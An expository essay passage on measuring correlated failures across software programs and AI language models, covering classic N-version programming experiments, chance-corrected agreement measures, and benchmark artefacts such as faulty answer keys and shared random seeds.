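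Suppose two systems each have a failure probability of 0.05 on half the tasks and 0.45 on the other half. Each system's average is 0.25, so independence predicts a joint failure rate of 0.25², or 0.0625. The true rate is the average of 0.05² and 0.45², which is 0.1025. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the failure probability across tasks.

When one system fails a task, we should also raise our estimate of the chance that the other will fail it. Given the first failure, there is a 90% chance that the task came from the hard half, so the second system fails with probability 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.41, up from 0.25. The estimate rises because the first failure is evidence that the task is hard, not because it affects the second system.

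The effect can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which 99% of the demands on a system never cause a failure, and each of the rest causes between 10% and 70% of programs to fail. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, about a hundred times higher. If one program fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too. Likewise, if two very capable models fail only a handful of the hardest tasks in a test, we should expect a large overlap.

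Knight and Leveson's data show the same pattern. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of all inputs, but on about 1.8% of the inputs where another given program had failed. Eckhardt and Lee's model can account for this if difficulty varied enough between inputs. A shared textbook could also have contributed, so the data don't show that varying difficulty was the only reason.

### When different methods find different tasks hard

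Eckhardt and Lee assume that both systems come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each system to come from a different development method, with its own difficulty function. If the methods are $A$ and $B$, the same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

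The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the table below, method A again fails 5% of the tasks in one half and 45% of those in the other. Method B fails 25% of tasks overall in every case, but how its failures are split between the two halves varies.

| Method B's failure rate on A's easy half | On A's hard half | Covariance | Probability that both fail |
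|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.1025 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.0825 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.0225 |

In the last row, the two systems fail together less often than independent systems would, which may rarely happen in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in data from another experiment. Littlewood and colleagues describe that other experiment as rather contrived, and they doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application.

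For two language models, the covariance is probably positive, since most models learn from similar kinds of text. Its size for a particular pair is hard to guess, because estimating the two difficulty functions properly would require many models built by each method, and an evaluator usually has only one model from each.

### Overlap among twenty tasks

Most evaluations are much smaller than Knight and Leveson's experiment. Suppose two models attempt the same 20 tasks and each fails six, including four that both fail.

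If all tasks are equally hard and nothing connects the models, the second model's six failures fall at random among the 20 tasks. Each has a 6 in 20 chance of landing on a task that the first model failed, so the expected overlap is 6 × 6/20 = 1.8. The probability of exactly $k$ shared failures is

$$P(k) = \binom{6}{k}\binom{14}{6-k} \bigg/ \binom{20}{6}$$

Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. The numerator is the number of ways to choose $k$ of the first model's failures and $6-k$ of its successes, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose six tasks from 20. Of those 38,760 ways, 1,365 include four of the first model's failures, 84 include five and one includes all six. The probability of an overlap of four or more is therefore 1,450/38,760, or about 0.04, which many researchers would report as statistically significant.

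Now suppose that seven of the tasks are hard, and that each model failed five of those and one of the other 13. Within each group, the failures still fall at random. The expected overlap is 5 × 5/7 + 1 × 1/13, or about 3.65. The two models must share at least three hard failures, because each model passed only two of the seven hard tasks. They share four or five with probability 11/21. The overlap is also four if they share three hard failures and the one easy failure, which adds 10/21 × 1/13. The total probability of an overlap of four or more is about 0.56.

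Once we allow for the seven hard tasks, the overlap is more likely than not even without a shared cause. By the $1/p$ rule, the likelihood ratio in favour of a shared cause is then at most 1/0.56, or about 1.8. If all tasks were equally hard, it could be as high as 1/0.037, or about 27.

The analysis depends on how the evaluator decides which tasks are hard. Using the two models' own failures would be circular, because any task that both failed would look hard, so the evaluator needs results from other models on the same tasks. Splitting tasks into two groups is crude, since difficulty still varies within each group and that variation adds to the overlap. Measures of agreement beyond chance need a baseline that accounts for difficulty. Otherwise, the evaluator will find agreement that provides little information about the models.

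### The same inputs, but not always the same mistake

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half involved more than one program. For instance, two programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Both tested for an angle of 0 degrees at one of the points but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. These mistakes caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in the other, and the first program failed on every input where the second did.

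But the same mistake doesn't always cause joint failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, yet it made two or more of them fail on the same input only eight times.

Different mistakes can also make programs fail on the same inputs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures back to the code. Some joint failures came from equivalent mistakes, while others came from apparently different mistakes that the same special cases exposed. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson recall being puzzled by joint failures whose faults lay in unrelated parts of the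 programs. They concluded that these failures were connected by what the programs had to compute for those inputs, and that the faulty lines needn't resemble each other.

*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) describes a clear case from another set of 20 programs. The programs had to find a faulty sensor in a unit with four faces by checking a relation between the two faces in each of the six possible pairs. On some inputs four of the six relations failed, and five programs mishandled this. One declared the whole system broken. Another counted each failed relation twice, once for each face, and had no instructions for a total of eight. A third followed up only the first failed relation, which gave the wrong answer in three of the 15 possible combinations of four failed relations.

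Walker and Caglayan class this as one conceptual error, because the programmers had generally assumed that the situation would never arise. Someone who looked only at the code would probably have counted several errors. The same ambiguity affects comparisons of language models, since two transcripts may both show a model ignoring an unusual case but then going wrong in different ways.

A NASA-led group that included one of Knight and Leveson's critics collected the same type of data from 20 other programs and, like Knight and Leveson, rejected independence. Knight and Leveson cite this finding in their reply to critics who blamed their result on a casual development process. Algirdas Avizienis, an early advocate of N-version programming, argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults.

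The specification itself may have misled the programmers, in which case an input is "hard" only because nobody made the right answer clear. Knight and Leveson thought their specification hadn't, because they had rewritten it after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. But *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which also covers 20 programs, attributes both of its difficult shared faults to an ambiguous specification.

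### Programs written by AI

In 2026, two groups tested whether programs written by language models fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. The researchers used 23 models in five coding agents (software that lets a model write and run code) and asked each model for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screening.

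On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent ($z = 29.20$). The 21 programs that did fail form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of this overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may cover them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) also covers them.

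A large $z$ is strong evidence against independence, but it doesn't measure how closely the systems are connected or how many causes are at work. The $z$ of 29 therefore doesn't show that AI-written programs are more independent than the programs from 1986, which gave a $z$ of 100. The 13 Pascal programs alone gave a $z$ of 253. They had 419 joint failures, almost as many as the full set of 48 programs, but independence predicted fewer than three. One very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and accounts for about three quarters of the 115 joint failures expected in the full set. Removing it would make the overlap look much more extreme without changing how the other programs fail.

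Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is persuasive for two conditions about angles, where the specification allows two readings that give different results in borderline cases. It is less so for the circle mistake, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer. One of the five agents, OpenAI's Codex, also had no failures on any input among its programs that passed the screening, so the circle condition was evidently hard for only some of the systems.

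*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, none among the largest available, on a far larger set of 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers asked for solutions in five programming languages, discarded those that failed basic tests, and compared the rest in pairs using the hypergeometric calculation. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would produce. On edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, 71.8% did.

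The baseline for these figures assumes that every test is equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues separated ordinary inputs from edge cases for this reason, but they acknowledge that difficulty may still vary within each group. For example, if two programs are too slow for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the largest inputs. The percentages show that failures aren't spread randomly across the tests, but they can't show how much of the overlap is left after accounting for difficulty.

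Their voting results better show how much shared failures matter in practice. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were 0.43 and 0.44 of what independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, the fractions were 0.27 and 0.24. Varying the prompt made little difference. So programs from different models fail more independently than programs from one model, although even the best pair of models did no better than the strongest model alone.

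Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. In one problem, which required working out whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns. Most of them had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Comparing only the failed tests would have made these programs look much more different than they were.

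### Is difficulty itself a shared cause?

Task difficulty is a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. In the example with easy and hard halves, let $C$ mean that a task comes from the hard half. The two systems fail independently within each half, so $C$ screens off one failure from the other. $C$ also makes each failure more probable. Sober and Steel's equation for the excess of joint failures gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is the variance that Eckhardt and Lee's formula adds.

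This cause lies in the tasks rather than the models, but the two are hard to separate because, as Littlewood and colleagues point out, a task's difficulty also depends on how people develop the programs. A sum that is hard for schoolchildren may be easy for accountants, so $\theta$ will differ between the two groups.

Suppose nearly all language models have learned the wrong circle formula from the same websites. The circle condition would then have a high $\theta$ among language models, and an evaluator who used other models' results to adjust for difficulty would find nothing unusual about any two that failed it. Yet the failures would have a shared cause in the training data. This adjustment is appropriate for testing whether two particular models have a special connection, but not for testing whether current models in general have the same gap, because it removes the effect of that gap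 from the comparison.

Comparing models with people can help show whether a shared failure comes from the models or the task. If most language models fail a task that nearly all competent people can do, the cause is probably in the models. If most people fail it too, the task itself is more likely to be the cause. Knight and Leveson's students also had trouble with geometry, which is some evidence that the anti-missile problem is simply tricky, though it doesn't rule out a bad formula in the models' training data. Showing that more training would fix the failure isn't enough to identify the cause, because training can help with almost any hard task, whatever makes it hard.

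Difficulty can also lead two studies to find the same failure when they have no tasks in common. If Team A and Team B both happened to choose tasks with four or five conditions to track, many models would miss one. Missed conditions could then be the most common failure in both studies, even if the two models tested had nothing relevant in common.

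## How far AI models' errors agree beyond chance

Any two models that attempt the same tasks will agree to some extent, so a raw count of shared failures is little evidence of a connection between them. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement they would expect if nothing connected the models. They make different assumptions about how much to expect, so the same answers can look like strong or weak evidence.

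### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed the best-known correction in 1960 as a way to check whether two people sort items into the same categories. Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

where $c_{obs}$ is the share of items on which the two agree and $c_{exp}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would give.

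In the earlier example, two models attempt 20 tasks and each fails six, including four that both fail. Both pass 12 tasks, so they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of tasks and both to fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

This baseline accounts for how often each model fails, but it treats all tasks as equally hard. If seven of the 20 tasks are hard, as in the second version of that example, we should expect 3.65 shared failures. Chance agreement then rises to 76.5%, and kappa falls to 0.15.

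### Failing the same items

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied kappa to image recognition. They calculated it from whether each answer was right or wrong, and called it error consistency. They compared sixteen neural networks with people on line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. In all three experiments, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. Agreement between networks and people was close to zero in two of the three.

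The sixteen networks had different designs but had all learned from the same image collection. They may have failed on the same pictures because of that collection or because of some other difference between such networks and people. Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use the same strategy. For instance, two sorting programs can work in different ways and always produce the same list.

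Unequal accuracies also limit how high kappa can go. Suppose one model passes 90 of 100 tasks and another passes 60. Even if the weaker model fails every task that the stronger one fails, they still disagree on 30 tasks, so they can agree on 70% at most. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%, which limits kappa to (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. A seemingly low kappa of 0.25 would therefore be close to the maximum for this pair, while two models that each pass 60 tasks could reach 1.

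Error consistency also counts two different wrong answers as agreement. In one task from *CGBench* (2025), a test of reasoning about clinical genetics, two models' right-or-wrong records had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.96. Their answers matched much less, because they usually gave different answers when they were wrong. The same items were hard for both models, but there is little sign that they shared particular false beliefs.

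### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. In a second, larger dataset, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs in this dataset chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking. Every pair exceeded the random rate, as did 97.5% of pairs in the smaller dataset.

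Random picking gives a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are much more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 80% of the models that miss a question, and the other two attract 10% each. Two unconnected models that both miss it will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, so tempting options alone could produce a figure like 60%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with failing models choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unconnected models would match that often if one option attracted about 93% of the wrong answers, and the paper attributes many of the errors to attractive wrong options.

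Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adapted kappa so that only identical answers count as agreement. Their measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for an option and add up these products over all the options, which gives the chance that the models would choose the same answer. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If every question has $n$ options, the expected agreement is

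$$c_{exp} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option.

Suppose the 20 tasks are four-option questions, each model puts all its probability on one option per question, and the two models chose the same wrong option on three of their four shared failures. They agree on 15 answers, or 75%. The expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 52%, so the corrected score is 0.23 ÷ 0.48, or 0.48. If they had chosen different wrong options on all four shared failures, the score would be only 0.17, while error consistency would still be 0.52.

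This baseline removes the agreement that two models reach simply by being accurate. It assumes that all questions are equally hard and that models spread their wrong answers evenly, so hard questions and tempting wrong answers can still raise the score.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models to measure how tempting the wrong answers are. They gave 38 models ten sets of test questions, with five attempts at each question, and compared all 703 pairs of models. For each pair, they took the cases in which at least one model was wrong and calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer. The expected rate is

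$$\frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i p_j} \times h$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The factor $h$ is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, which Tieman and Markou estimate from the other 36 models. They then apply the kappa formula to the observed and expected rates.

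In the 20-task example, there are eight tasks that at least one model fails, and both models give the same wrong answer on three of them, so the observed rate is 0.375. If the models failed independently, both would fail 0.09 ÷ 0.51, or 0.176, of the tasks that at least one fails. Suppose that when other models fail the same task, their wrong answers match 75% of the time, as these two models' do. The expected rate is then 0.176 × 0.75, or 0.132, and the corrected score is 0.28. Because these two models' wrong answers match no more often than other models' do, the whole 0.28 comes from failing the same tasks more often than chance predicts, which may be because those tasks are hard.

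Tieman and Markou's baseline removes the effect of tempting options but not the effect of difficulty. It also removes any mistake that nearly all models learned from the same source. A positive score is therefore evidence that two models fail together more often than their error rates and the usual wrong answers would predict, but it may greatly understate what language models in general have in common. The average score in their data is about 0.14.

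### Company, base model and accuracy

Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to find out which pairs of models agree most. A regression estimates each feature's contribution while holding the others fixed. In the larger dataset, models from the same company matched on 6.6 percentage points more of their shared errors, and models with the same base architecture on 7.6 points more. In the smaller dataset, where architecture was often unknown, a shared company added only 2.2 points.

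A shared company or architecture accounts for only a small part of the agreement. In the larger dataset, when two otherwise average models from different companies and with different architectures both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random picking.

Public information about lineage may also be incomplete. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A match that close suggests an undisclosed connection. The regression treats such pairs as unrelated, so it may understate the effect of lineage.

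Accuracy had a larger effect than company in the smaller dataset. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on about 14 percentage points more of their shared errors than two average models did, compared with 5 points in the larger dataset. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

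Better models may agree more often in their errors because they are converging on the same false beliefs, or because more of their remaining errors are on questions that draw models to the same wrong answer. Suppose 80% of the questions in a test are ordinary and 20% are trick questions. Every model fails 60% of the trick questions, always by choosing the same wrong option. On ordinary questions, weak models fail half the time and strong models fail 5% of the time, and all of them choose among three wrong options at random. Two unconnected weak models will then give the same wrong answer on 51% of the questions they both fail, and two unconnected strong models on 98%. The strong models match more often because almost all the questions they both fail are trick questions.

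Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major reason for the trend. This is some evidence against the trick-question explanation, but a question can be hard without having one especially tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to right and may attract the more accurate models.

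Tieman and Markou provide better evidence that something about the models themselves matters to how far their errors agree. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file compressor could use one model's response to shorten another's. After they adjusted for how often each character occurred, this measured how similarly the models put text together. The pairs most alike on this measure had an average score of 0.167 for shared wrong answers on the tests, compared with 0.086 for the least alike pairs.

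The open-ended prompts were separate from the test questions, so a few badly designed questions can't easily explain why similarity on the prompts predicted shared errors on the test. But the relationship was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12) after adjustment for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The correlation is negative because greater distance went with fewer shared errors. Without the adjustment for character frequency, the sign was reversed. Similar writing could also come from shared data, a common ancestor or similar training, so the result doesn't identify a cause.

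### Estimating unknown quantities

Models can also err in the same direction by different amounts. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 downloadable models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), so they were much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1.

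Each model answered each question about 350 times, so its average error on a question mostly reflects a consistent tendency rather than random variation. These average errors had a mean correlation of 0.83 across the 105 pairs of models. But the true answers ranged from $10^{-29}$ to $10^{90}$, and a few extreme questions produced errors large enough to dominate the calculation. Using ranks, limiting the size of errors, or leaving out the extreme questions reduced the correlation to between 0.64 and 0.67, which is still high.

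Models from the same family had a mean correlation of 0.833, compared with 0.825 for models from different families, a difference that chance could easily explain. The correlation was somewhat higher for models of the same generation, at 0.871 compared with 0.824 for models of different generations. With only 15 models, the study could have missed a modest family effect like the one Kim and colleagues found. Even so, most of the correlation must come from the questions or from something that models of different families have in common.

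Fortuna and Bertalanič list three possible causes of the correlated errors: shared knowledge from similar text, properties of the questions, and errors in the answer key. They say that the correlations can't distinguish between these. They also checked the answer key and found 29 questions on which the models agreed with one another but not with the key. The researchers could verify the value for four of these, and the models were right on all four. But removing all 29 questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

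### When every error contains the same outcome

A high correlation between forecasting errors can be even harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of a "yes" answer to 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the answers were already known. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

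Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. All models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters always give probabilities near 50%. Both will be about 0.5 too low when an event happens and about 0.5 too high when it doesn't. Their errors will be correlated even if neither knows anything and they have never had contact.

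The size of this effect is easy to work out, although the calculation here is the present author's own and not Spiro's. Suppose two sets of forecasts are independent of each other and of the outcomes, and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The correlation between their errors is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(o)}{\text{Var}(o) + \sigma^2}$$

where $o$ is the outcome. If half the events happen, the variance of the outcome is 0.25. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.25 ÷ 0.29, or about 0.86. Two independent and completely uninformative forecasters would thus show a higher correlation than Spiro's models did.

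Spiro's models did better than always answering 50%, with mean squared errors between 0.16 and 0.18 rather than 0.25. Suppose two forecasters give an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't, with independent random variation around those averages that has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each forecaster's mean squared error is 0.35² + 0.2² = 0.1625, close to that of the best of the three models. The two forecasters' errors correlate at 0.35² ÷ 0.1625, or 0.75, although they have nothing in common except the outcomes.

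If the random variation were 0.3 and the mean squared error stayed the same, the correlation would be 0.45. The shared outcomes could therefore account for nearly all of Spiro's 0.77 or only part of it, depending on how much the forecasts vary and how many events happened.

A fair baseline has to hold the outcome fixed, which an evaluator could do by calculating the correlation between errors separately for events that happened and events that didn't. Within each group the outcome is constant, so the correlation between errors equals the correlation between forecasts, which would be about zero for unconnected, uninformative forecasters. Public information would still raise the correlation, since most well-informed forecasters are wrong in the same direction before an upset election. The evaluator therefore also needs independent human forecasts of the same events, scored in the same way.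 Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but these are comparable only if the outcomes and the spread of forecasts were similar.

Spiro also argues that the models inherited human biases from their training data. Across five topics, the models' average errors correlated at 0.87 with those of human forecasters on questions settled before ChatGPT's release. But the models and the people forecast many of the same events, so the same outcomes again affect both sets of errors. If fewer new technologies arrived than anyone expected, both would appear too optimistic about technology.

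The same problem can arise whenever researchers subtract one reference value from several models' answers. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and defined each error as the model's rating minus a human rating. Any oddity in the human rating therefore becomes part of every model's error.

In the Fermi study, the true answer is the shared term. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their errors depended partly on the size of the true answer. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the straight-line part of this trend, the correlations between models were still between 0.60 and 0.69, so most of the agreement in their data has some other source.

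*When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) reports a case with newer models where a similar correction matters more. The models estimated regression coefficients, which express how strongly each variable predicts an outcome. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.96 over 34 coefficients. But a variable's relationship with the outcome can change when other variables are held fixed. Models that estimate the relationship without holding them fixed, when the correct answer does, will all be wrong in the same way. Correcting for this difference lowered the correlation on real datasets whose variables overlapped, but the correlation remained in a randomised test.

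### The odds before two studies match

These findings should raise the prior odds that any two language models share some weakness. Tieman and Markou's result is the most relevant to Team A and Team B because it links similarity on one set of tasks to shared errors on another, and the two teams' studies have no tasks in common. But nearly all the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and short answers, so it gives no reliable figure for failures in long agent tasks.

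The same findings make a match weaker evidence of a special connection between two models. If the alternative is random picking, one identical wrong answer would favour a relationship as close as that of Kim and colleagues' two Llama models by 0.97 ÷ 0.33, or about 2.9 to 1. If the alternative is an average pair of models, with its 60% match rate, the ratio is only about 1.6 to 1. Ten identical wrong answers, if each counted as separate evidence, would raise these ratios to more than 40,000 to 1 and about 120 to 1.

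Even if two models probably share some cause of their errors, any particular cause may be unlikely. Suppose we give a 60% probability to some shared cause in the models and split that equally among overlapping web text, a common ancestor model and similar training methods. Each then has a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Kim and colleagues' regression suggests that lineage contributes to shared errors, but it leaves most of the agreement between unrelated models unexplained. We can't determine from the correlations how much of the rest comes from common text, similar training or the test questions.

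## Agreement produced by the evaluation itself

Two teams working independently may use the same questions, answer key, prompt, random seed, judge model or list of categories, since many of these are free to download. A flaw in any of them can produce an artefact that looks like a weakness the models share.

### Wrong keys and broken questions

Suppose a test has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. Two good models answer those five correctly, and each makes five genuine mistakes elsewhere, independently of the other. Graded with this key, each model fails ten questions. If those failures were independent, we would expect one shared failure (10 × 10/100), but the models share at least five. On a multiple-choice test, they also choose the same "wrong" option on all five questions with a faulty key, which looks like strong evidence of a shared cause.

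The effect grows as models improve, because genuine mistakes become rarer while the faulty questions stay in the test. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six of the tests whose low scores had suggested that leading models struggle with advanced physics. Of 308 apparent errors, the physicists attributed 194 to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that rejected a correct answer, and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, the grader at first rejected "the entire limb" because the key had "entire_limb".

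After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by academic experts, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Ansari and colleagues removed the questions they judged faulty. But on another test, CritPt, they tried their own reference answers and grading before changing any questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the problems, compared with a published 32.3% on all 70.

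No single flaw was common to all six tests. Rule-based graders caused most of the false errors in two of them, while faulty questions and answer keys were the main problem found in the others. The tests agreed because most of these flaws lower a good model's score. Two studies can therefore agree on a low score because of different flaws, even if they share no questions or software.

Some real weaknesses remained. On 45 of the 462 questions in the corrected tests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an accepted answer at most once in four attempts. On one of these, it dropped a condition in all four attempts by using a wavelength of light that the question explicitly excluded.

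Tests can also inherit flaws from the way people build them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 programming tasks that one of the company's models had often failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. Both tests take their tasks from the history of real software projects. The developers wrote their checks for one particular change, so the checks can reject other correct solutions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in two popular tests, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, reappear in later tests built from them.

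A wrong answer that many models share is a good place to look for a faulty answer key. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, reviewed every wrong answer that appeared at least six times, then rescored all the models. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 5.3% of 69,168 test questions, but the audit covered only questions that at least one strong model had failed. An audit of this kind misses any question where every strong model gives the same wrong answer as the key, because those answers are scored as correct.

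### Shared seeds and prompts

Ali tested whether questions that go wrong together reveal missing knowledge, first within single models and then across 24 of them.

In the first part, a model takes the whole test up to 100 times, each called a pass. The model's knowledge doesn't change between passes, so each question has a fixed chance of a correct answer. Missing knowledge can make two questions fail often, but it can't make them fail on the same passes. If they do, something within each pass must link them.

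Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions and summarised the results with eigenvalues. A large eigenvalue means that a group of questions tends to go right or wrong together. If $N$ unrelated questions are each answered in $K$ passes, chance correlations should produce eigenvalues up to about

$$\left(1 + \sqrt{N/K}\right)^2$$

For Llama-3-8B, with 173 questions whose results varied and 100 passes, this limit is 5.36, and the largest eigenvalue was 4.97. The largest eigenvalue stayed below the limit in all twelve runs where the model drew each answer independently.

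The result changed when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest eigenvalue was then 10.0, compared with a limit of 2.69. If the shared random numbers happen to favour "B" when the model names its answer, they do so on every question in the pass. The model then tends to get the questions whose correct answer is B right and the others wrong. These gains and losses roughly cancel, so the total score for each pass looks normal.

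Sharing worked examples in the prompt had a similar effect. Llama-3-8B tended to copy the answer letters of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B didn't, but two of its passes still agreed more on borderline questions if their prompts shared an example. Two teams that test one model with the same questions, prompt and seed may therefore do little more than repeat a single study.

### A preference for one letter

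In the second part, 24 models answered the same 500 four-option questions. Strong models get more questions right than weak ones, and this alone makes results on different questions correlate. Ali therefore compared the results with simulations in which models differed only in overall skill. One further pattern had an eigenvalue of 49.9, above the 99th percentile of the simulations.

To find the source of the pattern, Ali rotated the answer options, so that a correct answer might move from B to C while the question stayed the same. A pattern caused by a knowledge gap should stay with the question, whereas one caused by a preference for a letter should follow the letter. The pattern followed the letter, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with −0.06 to 0.16 for the question.

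Much of the excess came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. It therefore scored well when the correct answer was A and worse than random guessing when it wasn't. Removing this model lowered the eigenvalue to 35.0, which skill alone could explain, while removing any other single model left it between 47.1 and 52.4. A smaller excess remained without Llama-3.2-1B, and some of it was still linked to the answer letters.

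Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four rotations. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference has at most a 1 in 256 chance of passing this test on any question. The remaining agreement was barely significant, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 against two versions of the skill simulation. It was no longer significant when Ali kept only one model from each of two closely related pairs: Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and its successor Llama-3.1-8B. The models in each pair may fail together because they share training data, but Ali didn't test that. Removing only Llama-3.2-1B also made the result non-significant.

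None of this rules out shared gaps in knowledge, because the test has limited power. Within one model, it detected a linked group of nine questions in at most a quarter of simulations. Across models, it usually found a second skill as important as the first, but it found a second skill half as important only about a fifth of the time. Many real gaps would be narrower than these, because not knowing one tax rule might affect only a handful of questions. The models were also small, with at most 22 billion parameters.

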